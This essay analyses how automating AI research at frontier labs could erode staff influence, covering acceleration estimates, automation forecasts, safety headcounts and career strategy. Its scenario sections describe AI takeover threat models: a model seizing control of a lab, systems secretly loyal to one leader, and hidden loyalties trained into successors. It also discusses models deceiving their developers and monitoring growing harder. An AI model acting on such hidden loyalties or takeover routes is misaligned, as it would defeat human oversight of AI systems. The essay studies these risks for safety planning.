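The newest measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes in detail. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice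 as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The main evidence is an index of benchmark scores that has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

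METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Taken literally, this means that without AI help the pace would fall from 2 to about 1.2 times the old rate. Staff leverage depends on how far the pace would fall without the staff, and METR published no estimate of that. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This is weak evidence against the idea that a shortage of people to direct agents will soon hold the company back.

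A disputed staff poll gives a rough way to estimate how much Anthropic's staff contribute to the lab's pace. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much more they produced with its model Mythos Preview than they would without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller. METR (2026) has doubts about such polls and recommended that Anthropic's internal surveys use a larger sample, different framing and finer answer options. It also noticed that an earlier summary had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR (2026) also surveyed technical workers and found it hard to determine how much people overestimate their gains.

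Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observed, or roughly fortyfold. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guesses that speeding up everyone's work about fivefold would be enough.

Anthropic's own estimate implies that its pace depends on its staff about half as much as Redwood's estimate suggests, which would give staff less leverage. These comparisons assume that progress grows as a fixed power of the speed at which staff work. If a fivefold speedup doubles progress, as Redwood estimates, then halving everyone's speed would cut progress by about 26%. If doubling takes a fortyfold speedup, as Anthropic estimates, the cut would be only about 12%. Under either estimate, losing half the staff would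 probably do somewhat less harm than halving everyone's speed, because people who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's efforts.

### Hiring and pay

OpenAI plans to have 8,000 employees by the end of 2026, nearly twice as many as in March, according to *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), published on the anonymous site Intelligibberish. If agents were already replacing staff, labs might hire fewer people. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reports that OpenAI grew from 375 employees in February 2023 to 770 later that year, when Anthropic had just grown from 85 to 300.

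However, total headcount is a poor measure of research staff, since a lab could double its workforce without expanding its research department. Denain and Hutcheson, who analysed job postings for the research group Epoch AI, found that sales and related hiring had risen sharply at both OpenAI and Anthropic over the past year. OpenAI plans to hire product and sales staff as well as researchers and engineers.

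Meta paused hiring in its AI division in August 2025 and cut about 600 jobs there in October, while it kept recruiting for its newest research group. Alexandr Wang, who ran the division, told staff in a memo that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to make a decision. Meta wanted less bureaucracy and didn't claim that agents had taken over the work. Whatever the reason for the cuts, having fewer conversations before a decision gives staff fewer chances to object to it.

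Pay is a more direct sign of how scarce researchers are, but the best-known packages date from 2025, before labs used agents so heavily. High pay also doesn't show that labs expect to need researchers for long. A lab would have good reason to pay researchers a lot now if it thought that the next three years would decide the race and that agents would do the research afterwards.

Averages could also hide a split between researchers. If agents take over execution while people still set the direction of research, pay should rise for researchers with excellent judgment and stagnate for those who mainly carry out other people's ideas. The first sign might be fewer openings for beginners, which would later leave the lab with fewer experienced researchers.

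Labs also compete for staff on more than pay. Fortune (2025) reported in June that Anthropic had tried to give employees more autonomy, partly to compete with the high salaries at large technology companies. Employees praised its openness to debate and the freedom it gave researchers. This freedom is a form of influence. A lab that needed its researchers less could withdraw it well before cutting anyone's salary, and the loss would not appear in pay data.

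### Safety staff as a share of employees

In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson tried to count the people who work on safety at the labs, and concluded in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) that they might all fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives the count as about 373 people working full-time on safety, or 3.4% of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI had about 200 of them and xAI had two or three.

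The number of safety staff depends on the definition of safety work. A researcher who trains models to follow instructions more reliably might count as safety staff at one lab and capabilities staff at another. The total workforce also includes salespeople and lawyers. If only a third of the 11,000 did research, safety staff would make up about a tenth of the researchers.

Growth could lower safety staff's share of a lab's workforce without anyone losing a job. If OpenAI reaches 8,000 employees and still has 200 safety staff, they will make up 2.5% of the company. A smaller share needn't mean less safety work, since 50 people with good agents may now run more tests than 200 could two years ago. But there would be only 50 safety staff to object to a release, resign over it or tell a board member what they had seen.

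A single headcount can't show a trend, and it is a poor measure of leverage, because a team of ten that can block a release has more power than a hundred people who write reports that nobody has to read.

### Measures the labs could publish

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose fourteen measures of automation and its effects. Those in the table bear most closely on staff influence.

| Measure | What it could reveal about staff | What OpenAI and Anthropic have published |
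|---|---|---|
| Researcher headcount | Whether labs need fewer researchers | No regular figures for researchers alone |
| Capital share of R&D spending | How far spending has moved from people to machines | No company-wide figure |
| Distribution of compute | Which kinds of research get chips | Anthropic: one week in July 2026 |
| Researchers' time | Whether people still direct and check the work | No breakdown |
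| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Whether people or models make the important choices | No count |
| Permission lists for AI | What agents may do without asking anyone | No full list |
| Reviews of past oversight | Which errors human reviewers missed | Anthropic: one study of past bugs |

Capital share is the part of R&D spending that goes to compute and other equipment instead of pay. OpenAI's figures give a rough version of this share for individual researchers. If a researcher with median agent use earns $500,000, agents make up 23% of the combined cost of the researcher and the agents. For a researcher with the same pay at the 90th percentile of agent use, the share is 78%.

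Capital share is harder to interpret for a whole lab. A lab that spends $9 billion on chips for experiments and $1 billion on staff has a capital share of 90% even if it uses no AI agents. Chan, Winter and colleagues therefore want labs to report separately what they spend on people, on compute for experiments, and on compute for running AI agents that do research. If spending on agents rose while spending on people fell, that would be decent evidence that agents were replacing staff. If both rose, the lab would probably still need people to direct the agents.

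Chan, Padarath and colleagues consider data on headcount, compute and capital share relatively straightforward to collect, whereas tracking researchers' time takes more effort. They accept that labs may want to share commercially sensitive figures only with auditors or officials. METR has already seen Anthropic's headcount data on such terms, but the public can't use it.

None of the published figures measures influence. The figures from both companies fit the stage at which people direct the work and agents carry it out, so staff may have gained leverage even while they gave up many small decisions.

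The use of AI in high-stakes decisions is the measure closest to influence, and a lab could begin measuring it with its existing records. For each of its last hundred decisions to scale up, pause or release a model, the lab could note who first proposed the chosen option, whether anyone objected, and whether the objection changed anything. Repeating this every six months would show whether staff were losing their say, even if nobody had resigned or written an open letter.

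## Forecasts and scenarios of when staff would stop being needed

People at the leading labs still choose the research that their agents carry out. Most of the recent forecasts that give a date put the point when AI could take over this remaining work between 2027 and the end of 2028. But the forecasters mean different things by this, and several work at the labs or have a cause to promote.

### The dated forecasts

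OpenAI has set target dates for automating AI research. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) describes a livestream in which Altman said the company was aiming for an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. OpenAI now gives March 2028 as the date for the researcher, and by its own measurements it met the intern deadline. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) explains that the 2028 system could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. OpenAI wants the system to work under human supervision, so the company could hit its target and still need many researchers.

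OpenAI benefits if investors and recruits believe the date. It also defined what counts as an intern and judged for itself whether it had built one. Still, it announced a demanding deadline a year ahead and says it met it, which is some reason to take the next one seriously. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), strongly expects that the present speed of progress could continue until AI systems largely drive their own development. This expectation is based on internal results that outsiders can't check.

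In *Import AI 455*, Jack Clark of Anthropic (2026) uses public information to estimate an approximately 60% chance that a frontier model will be able to train its own successor without human help by the end of 2028, and a 30% chance for 2027. His evidence is a set of benchmarks. On a task of making a small training program run faster, the average speedup from Anthropic's models rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A person needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of four times. Agents did less well at fine-tuning small models. The best scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for versions that people had trained.

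Clark concludes that AI can already automate much of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, and that most progress in the field comes from such work. The main doubt is whether AI can supply the occasional original idea. Clark thinks that if the prediction fails, it will be because current methods have a fundamental deficiency. Taken literally, this implies that Clark sees a nearly 40% chance of such a deficiency. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which was publicly making a similar case that week. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had an early look at a company research agenda that described signs of AI speeding up its own development.

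In May, Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, told Qureshi about conversations with forecasters in the San Francisco Bay Area. Some of those he thought had the best track records on AI had put the chance of automated AI R&D in 2026 at about 10%. Todd didn't name them or explain their methods, and he was promoting a careers book whose advice is more urgent if time is short. As of December, no lab has announced full automation, but this is hardly evidence against the forecasters, who thought there was about a 90% chance it wouldn't happen this year.

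Chan, Winter and colleagues extrapolate from METR's measurements of time horizons, meaning the length of tasks, measured by how long they take a human, that a model completes with about 50% success. Time horizons doubled roughly every seven months at first and have doubled about every three months since 2024. If the faster trend continues, by mid-2028 AI systems will be able to complete projects that take an expert several months.

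This date is sensitive to the doubling time. Clark gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for the best model of February 2026. Reaching 500 hours, or three months of full-time work, would take between five and six doublings. That would happen in mid-2027 at the faster pace and in spring 2029 at the slower one, so mid-2028 allows for some slowdown. But an agent that completes half of a set of well-specified projects is still a long way from being able to run a research department.

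The newest and most aggressive forecast is the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Lifland and colleagues think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They mean that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. The forecast rests mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, from which they calculate that AI is speeding up progress 1.7 times. Their simple extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. One of these, which extends the recent rise in automated work at Anthropic, gives late 2027.

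Lifland and colleagues want labs to pause or slow down. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they warn that their modelling may contain errors. Their forecasts have moved a lot. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that little had changed. At that point Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, but less than three months later he thought 2027 was likely. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, a speedup as large as the one they now infer had less than a 4% chance. A miss that big is a reason to expect automation sooner, but also to trust the model less.

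These forecasts are less independent than they seem. Clark and Pachocki co-authored the paper with Chan and colleagues, Todd cites Clark, and much of the evidence comes from METR. If METR's measurements overstate what AI can do in real research, most of these dates are too early. A deliberate slowdown, which Altman and Amodei called for in September, would also push those dates back.

### Why the change could be abrupt

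A lab can put better software to work in its own research almost immediately, whereas better chips take years to design and manufacture. As AI systems take over more research tasks, each improvement in them speeds up a larger share of the work on the next improvement. Chan and colleagues model what happens once AI does all of it:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

- $A$ is the quality of the lab's AI software.
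- $E$ is the amount of research labour, human or artificial.
- $\lambda$ measures how much extra labour adds. It is lower when researchers duplicate each other's work.
- $\beta$ measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves.

Under full automation, Chan and colleagues assume that $E$ grows in proportion to $A$, because better software lets a lab run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, on the same chips. Whether progress speeds up depends on the returns to research effort, $r = \lambda/\beta$. Each doubling of research effort eventually yields roughly $r$ doublings of software quality. If $r$ is below 1, the AI workforce grows too slowly to make up for ideas getting harder to find, and progress fades. If $r$ is 1, progress continues at the same rate, and if $r$ is above 1, it accelerates.

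Chan and colleagues use estimates by Ho and Whitfill, who looked at historical data from three areas of AI research and found central values of $r$ between 1.2 and 1.9. On average, $\lambda$ was 1.40 and $\beta$ was 1.01, which means that each doubling of software quality takes only 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as recent data on training efficiency suggest, nine doublings take:

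$$4.5 \times \frac{1 - 0.76^9}{1 - 0.76} \approx 17 \text{ months}$$

By then progress would be more than ten times as fast as today. The first four doublings would take a little over a year, and the other five would take less than five months altogether.

The estimates of $r$ are very uncertain. For two of the three areas, the 90% credible interval includes values below 1, and one interval runs from 0.38 to 2.7. Compute was growing quickly in the years the data cover, so some gains attributed to software may have come from chips, which would make the estimates too high. Most estimates also exclude improvements that labs make to models after initial training, which could make them too low.

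These 17 months begin only when AI is doing all the research, so the calculation doesn't predict when staff will stop being needed. It is more relevant to the influence they might still have afterwards, for example as witnesses or advisers. At ten times today's speed, the lab would make nearly six months' worth of progress in the 17 days that the tester in the earlier example needs to prepare an objection.

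Chan and colleagues name four frictions that could slow the acceleration, but only one would clearly keep a lab dependent on its researchers. Diminishing returns, which $r$ already reflects, and shortages of compute and data would slow AI researchers down without making human ones more useful. On current trends, the stock of internet data will expand too slowly after 2028 to sustain progress even at today's pace. A shortage of chips can leave researchers with nothing to direct, as in the example of the lab with 100 researchers. Some processes also take time, such as training runs of three months or more. These delays would give staff longer to raise an objection without giving them more power to insist on it.

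Staff who can do hard-to-automate tasks keep some leverage. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical model in which automation can overcome the bottlenecks these tasks create if it advances fast enough in both software and hardware research. They acknowledge that nobody has data on which tasks are likely to stay hard to automate, or on how much those tasks would hold progress back.

### The view that people and organisations set the pace

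Narayanan and Kapoor, two of the best-known critics of such forecasts, compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They restated their position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). The three expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit that transformation more than the technology will. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years.

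An AI lab has fewer of these obstacles than a hospital. Its research takes place mostly on computers, its leaders want to automate it, and it doesn't need a clinical trial before letting an agent run an experiment. Chan and colleagues expect AI R&D to be among the first kinds of work to be automated, for similar reasons and because AI companies understand their own work well. Lab staff could therefore lose their influence within a few years even if Kapoor and colleagues are right about society in general.

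Their other argument, which bears more directly on staff, is that they see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with easily checked answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. In their tests, frontier agents carried out open-ended AI research and wrote papers about it, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. Chan and colleagues, however, cite an automated system whose paper passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, though they note that workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference.

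If this gap persists, labs will still need people with research taste, and those people will keep their leverage. Kapoor and colleagues don't predict how long the gap will last, but they take the automation of AI research seriously enough to plan regular tests with newer models. They also have a stake in the answer, since their article announces a nonprofit founded on this view.

Organisational habits could still slow a lab's move from staff to agents. If agents could only just do research alone and staff did it far better, the lab would have no reason to hand the work over. Even once the agents were better, managers would need time to learn when to trust them. Until then, staff would keep the influence that comes from doing the work.

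### Scenarios and what they assume about resistance

Scenarios are weaker evidence than forecasts. A scenario can show that a series of events is coherent, but not that it is likely, and each added detail makes the whole series less likely. Scenarios are useful here mainly for showing how staff would have to behave for a lab's leaders, or its models, to end up in sole control.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes a hypothetical lab that builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits as well. Managers argue successfully that these would harm productivity, so the system will follow legal but unethical instructions, including instructions to give its successors hidden loyalties. The engineers object but don't resign or go public, even though the lab presumably still needs them. Their response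 is plausible, since a dispute over a technical specification is unlikely to unite a workforce.

A more dramatic scenario is set in 2030. The US government has combined all frontier AI development into one project, led by the fictional Dr Nathan Reeves. Once the project has an AI system that can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He orders these systems to make every later system secretly loyal to him, including those in the army's drones and tanks. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House.

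The researchers in this scenario don't resist. They had leverage until they finished building the system that could replace them, and the scenario assumes that they didn't foresee losing it or couldn't agree to act. Gradual replacement makes that more believable, since no single departure looks like an emergency. A government monopoly on frontier AI would also leave them without a competitor to join. But the project would be dismissing many well-informed people, and the scenario is believable only if all of them keep quiet or go unheard.

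In other scenarios the lab's own models end up in charge. This could happen through an unintentional takeover, an implicit handoff or an explicit handoff. In an unintentional takeover, a model seizes control of the company against the wishes of many people there. Staff resist, or would if they knew, but they notice too late or can no longer shut the model out.

In an implicit handoff, the gradual kind described earlier, the chief executive keeps the title but approves whatever a model drafts, and employees no longer seriously check the model's work. Nobody resists, because by then a person who interferes is more likely to introduce a mistake than to fix one. In an explicit handoff, the board openly appoints a model to run the company. Staff could oppose that, but many may be happy to retire if they own stock and expect its value to rise.

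The implicit handoff requires the fewest unusual events and gives staff the least to organise against. OpenAI's employees revolted in 2023 within days of the board's sudden, public decision to fire Sam Altman, but an implicit handoff might never involve a decision that staff could try to reverse.

### Why influence need not end when automation arrives

The forecasts would not give the date on which staff lose their influence even if they were accurate. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, distinguishes three levels of automation by asking what would happen if all the people, or all the AI systems, stopped working:

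- Adequacy is the point at which AI could make at least some progress alone.
- Parity is the point at which losing the AI would slow the work more than losing the people.
- Supremacy is the point at which the work would go faster without people.

Cotra warns that changing the definition can easily double or triple the expected wait. In April, she thought AI research was already very close to adequacy and might reach parity a couple of years after that, which suggests parity in about 2030 or somewhat sooner.

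At adequacy, a walkout would still be a catastrophe for the lab. Even at parity, people would probably remain better than AI at many important tasks. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. That milestone is close to parity, because their definition compares AI without people to people without AI. A real lab would have both, so in a walkout it would lose the difference between what a mixed team can do and what AI can do alone, which could still be large.

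| Milestone | Date | What a lab might still lose if its researchers left |
|---|---|---|
| AI researcher that works under human supervision | March 2028 (company target) | The supervision, and whatever the system does badly |
| AI can complete projects that take an expert several months | Mid-2028 | The choice of projects and the judging of results |
| A frontier model can train its successor unaided | 60% by the end of 2028 | Speed, and perhaps the successor's quality |
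| AI alone is better than the best people alone | Probably 2027 | The advantage of a mixed team |

Cotra's definition of full automation also leaves staff with some leverage. It requires that firing all of a lab's technical staff would slow its progress by less than 25%. With a slowdown just below that limit, the lab would lose almost three months of progress a year, so it would do better to grant staff a month of extra testing than to lose them all.

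Staff could lose their influence before their work is automated if leaders restricted access to the best models. Forethought thinks that, as labs tighten access, chief executives could demand unrestricted and unmonitored use for themselves. Employees would find this hard to prevent. Their work might still be essential, so losing them would still hurt the lab, but they might never threaten to leave because they wouldn't know what the leaders were doing with the models. A lab could reach this point before any of the dates in the table, just as Dempsey's twelve-month window for safety staff could close for financial reasons.

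Staff could also keep their influence after research is automated if labs have to wait for proof that their models are safe. Pachocki expects that confidence in monitoring will increasingly limit AI progress, because models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing. Pachocki also wants today's voluntary safety policies to become mandatory standards, which outside auditors or governments could enforce. A lab would then need people who could show that its next model met the standard, and a regulator might refuse to accept one AI system's assurance about another. These people would mostly be safety staff, who have had little leverage of their own so far. The leverage they gained could last for years after agents had learned to run the research. They would lose it if regulators accepted safety evidence produced by AI systems alone, or if a lab's leaders decided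 that a competitor was too close to wait.

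## What this means for careers built on influence from inside

People who join a lab to make AI safer are betting that they will have influence there long enough to use it. The time they need depends on their plan. Someone who hopes to join the top leadership may need ten years, while someone who wants to run one experiment on an unreleased model may need a few months.

### The published advice

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours published its guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* in 2023 and last revised it substantially in August 2024. The guide's overall recommendation is "it's complicated". 80,000 Hours thinks some lab jobs that directly address catastrophic risks, such as safety research, protecting models from theft, and designing the rules for releasing them, are among the most useful anywhere. It advises readers to avoid most other lab jobs unless they strongly trust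 the company's leaders, because those jobs mainly help the company succeed and so bring dangerous AI closer.

The organisation says the chance to change a lab's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to join, though it can be a bonus for people who expect to do good in other ways.

In 2024, 80,000 Hours expected AI to transform the world over the coming decades. Its newer page, *What should you do next?*, tells lab employees that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". It gives three examples from OpenAI. Current staff won clarifications and commitments about the company's political activities. Jade Leung, who once led OpenAI's governance work, is now chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo went on to found the AI Futures Project. In two of the three examples, people used what they had learned at the lab after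 leaving it. The page also invites readers to apply for career advice, which gives 80,000 Hours a reason to stress urgency.

Benjamin Todd, its co-founder, gave much the same short answer in May 2026 on *Your Biggest Lever*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast. Todd thinks people disagree about lab jobs largely because they disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Those who think a catastrophe is very likely, and that alignment research has no hope of preventing it, see an indefinite pause as the only option, which a lab job does nothing to bring about. Those who think humanity will probably get through, and want to improve the odds, are much keener on such jobs. Todd also distrusts the case for joining a lab because it would be so convenient if the most useful job in the world were at a famous company that pays extremely well.

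Some opponents advise against every job at these companies, including safety jobs. They argue that no newcomer can slow a lab from inside, because the most reckless competitor sets the pace. They also argue that if a safety finding makes a lab's models more useful, the lab will use it to build the next product. Defenders reply that a tiny improvement is worth a career. If labs have a 20% chance of building superhuman AI safely and failure would kill everyone, a person whose work raises that chance to 20.01% saves about 800,000 lives on average.

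The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that one person can raise the odds that much and that the same work doesn't lower them in other ways. If the work also makes superhuman AI arrive sooner, and the lost preparation time lowers the odds by 0.01 percentage points, the two effects cancel out. Raising the odds also gets harder for one person as agents take over more tasks, unless that person does something the agents don't.

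### Joining now or training first

An invented example shows how the risk of losing influence affects when to join a lab. Someone who joins now has 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3 units of influence over the next six years, a total of 12. If the same person first trains for three years, perhaps by taking a doctorate, they then have 5 units a year for three years, a total of 15. With no risk of losing influence, training first therefore gives them more influence over the six years.

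If staff influence has a fixed chance $h$ of ending for good after each year, the expected total is:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{6} (1-h)^{t-1} I_t$$

Here $I_t$ is the influence the person has in year $t$ if staff still have any.

| Yearly chance that staff influence ends | Join now | Train first |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 15 |
| 10% | 8.7 | 9.9 |
| 20% | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| 40% | 3.4 | 2.1 |

The two choices are equal at a risk of about 19% a year. Above that, training is the worse choice because all of its benefits come late. At 40% a year, staff have only a 22% chance of still having influence in the fourth year, when the trained person starts work. If the end date were certain, training would be the better choice only if influence lasted at least five years.

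Jack Clark forecasts a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 a model will be able to train its successor unaided, or about 37% a year over the two years left. If staff influence ended when that happened, joining now would come out ahead, 3.7 to 2.6. But staff could lose their influence sooner or keep some of it for years afterwards, so a forecast of automation is only a rough guide to $h$.

Todd is more favourable to training. Someone who spends a year becoming 20% more productive makes up for the lost year in about five years, so Todd thinks even people who expect only about five useful years should do this kind of training. That calculation leaves out the chance that their influence ends in the meantime. Including it, the year of training is worthwhile only if $h$ is below about 17%, however long the career, because 1.2 × (1 − $h$) has to exceed 1. Todd adds that many people can gain much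 more than 20%. A year that made someone 50% more productive would be worthwhile at any $h$ below a third.

The example's most serious omission is the harm people do by speeding up AI. If each year at the lab also does one unit of harm until influence ends, joining now gives net influence of 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 2 in successive years. Training first gives 4 a year from the fourth year. Training first then comes out ahead even at a risk of 40%, by 1.7 to 1.0, because the trained person spends three fewer years speeding up AI.

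A researcher's leverage over a lab also tends to rise and fall with the harm they do by speeding up its research. While human direction is scarce, a researcher whose departure would make the lab lose many projects adds that many by staying. Once compute is the limit, the same researcher has no leverage, but they also hardly speed anything up. Safety staff may do much less harm than this pattern suggests, depending on their work.

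The example also assumes that influence ends all at once and that labs will still hire newcomers in three years. Labs may stop hiring newcomers while they still listen to senior staff, and then the person who trained first would never get in. The example leaves out the value of knowledge that people take from a lab to another job. It also assumes that they stay, although Todd says that people who disagree with a company's mission tend to last only a couple of years. If both people quit after two years and there is no risk, joining now is worth 2 units and training first is worth 10. At a risk of 40%, training first is still worth slightly more, at 1.7 units compared with 1.6.

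A person's starting point also matters a lot. Todd told Qureshi that a new graduate and a senior government official have very different leverage. Someone who could have 5 units of influence this year has no reason to wait.

### Rising to a senior post

A person who hopes to steer a lab from a senior post relies mainly on giving expert advice and on choosing and training colleagues. Both take time. Someone who joins as a junior researcher in early 2027 might reach a safety committee in 2032, well after most of the forecast dates for automation. Even before then, leaders who can get answers from AI agents and carry out decisions through them will need middle managers less.

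In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner, a former researcher there who held no senior post, describes trying to stop Google from signing a Pentagon deal without limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Turner had lunch with Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, and later wrote directly to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis passed the proposal to senior policy staff, but nobody took it up before Google signed, which senior managers had insisted it wouldn't do. Turner thinks the campaign may have made the Pentagon more hesitant, but says the final contract had even weaker restrictions than OpenAI's.

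This is one person's account of a dispute in which the US government was pressing for the opposite outcome. Still, Turner reached the company's top leadership and got nothing. A higher rank might not have helped, since Google signed even though Dean had publicly backed Anthropic in its lawsuit against the government.

80,000 Hours suggests that employees can help by becoming part of a company's conscience, especially at a smaller company, though the largest labs are no longer small. The organisation also guesses that criticism carries more weight when it comes from a high performer, so it advises people to spend almost all their time doing their jobs well. That advice may become less useful as agents take over the work in which people used to stand out.

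For a newcomer, rising through the ranks is probably the weakest of the common plans unless automation comes much later than most forecasters expect. Working from inside makes more sense for people who are already senior, and for those who aim to influence a particular decision, such as which experiments get compute or what the automatic monitors look for, instead of aiming for a rank. A mid-level employee might get a job with influence over such a decision within a year or two.

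### Being there at the critical time

The case for being present at the critical time is called "ten people on the inside". Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, attributes it to Redwood Research. The idea is that if nobody is going to stop the labs, a few employees who care about the right things could make a great difference by acting at the right moment.

The typical setting is a lab of about 1,000 researchers that is rushing ahead and doesn't take seriously the danger that its models might deceive it, but has ten people who do. They can't delay a release, but they can monitor the agents that work inside the company or gather evidence that a model is deceiving its developers, as long as the company finds it easier to allow this than to fire them. Todd thinks the first few safety measures may be the easiest and do the most good, so even a small group could help a lot.

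Sceptics think this overrates what ten employees could do. They argue that almost every useful measure makes somebody else's work harder, and that in a large company the ten would spend much of their time finding out whom to ask. Optimists think the ten, who would be 1% of 1,000 researchers, could get up to 3% of the lab's compute because much of what they want is so obviously reasonable. Sceptics expect about 0.3%.

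Rohin Shah's experience at Google DeepMind partly supports the sceptics. Shah told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that his safety team's bottleneck is now getting obviously useful measures into a complicated organisation, rather than finding the ideal approach. He said a safety feature for the Gemini models has to fit hundreds of interacting constraints.

But agents could make a small group much more productive for a while. If a lab spends $1 billion a year on research compute, 0.3% of that is $3 million, enough for more than 160 experiments like the $18,000 safety study that agents ran at Anthropic in April 2026. Ten people could run a research programme that used to need a department, although they would still have to persuade other teams to use the results.

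People who join a lab to influence it from inside rely mainly on doing the work themselves, so they lose their influence if leaders restrict the newest models to a group that excludes them, or if agents change the lab's systems faster than staff can follow. Either could happen before full automation. Dissenters could also leave too soon. One who joins in early 2027 and lasts two years would leave after the earliest forecast dates but before the later ones.

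Working inside a lab to influence it is most worthwhile for people who can get their safeguards running before the critical time, while colleagues still have time to help. It also takes an unusual temperament. Todd thinks most people can't join a company they consider reckless and make it better, but he finds it scary to imagine a top lab where nobody worries about safety.

### Doing safety research with a lab's models

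Safety researchers have influence through their findings, which can stay useful after the researchers lose their influence over the lab's decisions. A method published in 2027 for detecting deception may still help in 2030, even if employees have no influence by then. Doing safety research therefore depends less than the other plans on how long staff influence lasts.

Todd considers the labs some of the best places in the world for this research, because they have some of the strongest teams and the people who discover something can also work on getting it into the product. But he also credits outsiders with excellent work, such as Redwood Research, which helped pioneer AI control, the study of safeguards meant to work even if a model tries to get around them.

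Whether a researcher needs to work inside a lab depends on the project. Labenz points out that worrying new behaviour can appear suddenly between one generation of models and the next, so aligning the best openly available model may be quite different from aligning a lab's newest one. But researchers who study how models work internally still have plenty to learn from open models. Todd wants anyone who joins a lab to have a concrete strategy and to know why they can't carry it out elsewhere.

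AI agents are already weakening the plan of gaining influence by working inside a lab, as Anthropic's April experiment showed. A researcher whose contribution is running experiments well could be replaceable within a year or two, while one who chooses good problems may have longer. Labs can also run short of compute.

Shah's team now wants more software engineering relative to machine-learning research, though research taste still matters. But agents are very good at software engineering, so knowing which team will object to a safeguard, and why, should stay valuable for longer than engineering skill.

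Safety research can also do harm. Training models on people's ratings of their answers began as a way to make the models behave, but it also made chatbots useful enough to attract heavy investment. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk overall, but notes that experts disagree strongly about which research does. A project is less likely to do this kind of harm if it would help people notice a dangerous model without making that model more useful to customers.

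### Keeping a public resignation in reserve

An employee who is prepared to resign publicly can have influence even if they are easy to replace. That influence depends on credibility, which comes from having seen the work and given something up. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon as saying he no longer had anything to gain by pushing up Anthropic's valuation.

Automation weakens this plan when employees no longer know much more than outsiders, either because leaders restrict access or because agents do the work. The public may also pay less attention to the tenth resignation than to the first, though resignations can also reinforce each other. Joe Benton had already left Anthropic's safety team when Coxon resigned, and Coxon's example prompted Benton to explain why sooner than planned.

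A resignation works only once, and many people find reasons to put it off. Pay at the labs often rewards staying for the first few years, and 80,000 Hours says this leads some people to leave later than they think they should. It recommends keeping savings, friends and sources of ideas outside the company. Because standards slip gradually, Todd suggests writing down in advance what would make you act and telling friends who will hold you to it.

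An employee might write, "I will resign if the company releases a model that its own testers say breaks its safety policy." But staff could also lose control of a lab gradually, without any such breach. A second condition with a date would cover that case, for example, "On 1 July I will leave unless I can name one decision this year that changed because of something I said." Neither condition is useful if the employee can't afford to resign.

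### Staying as a witness

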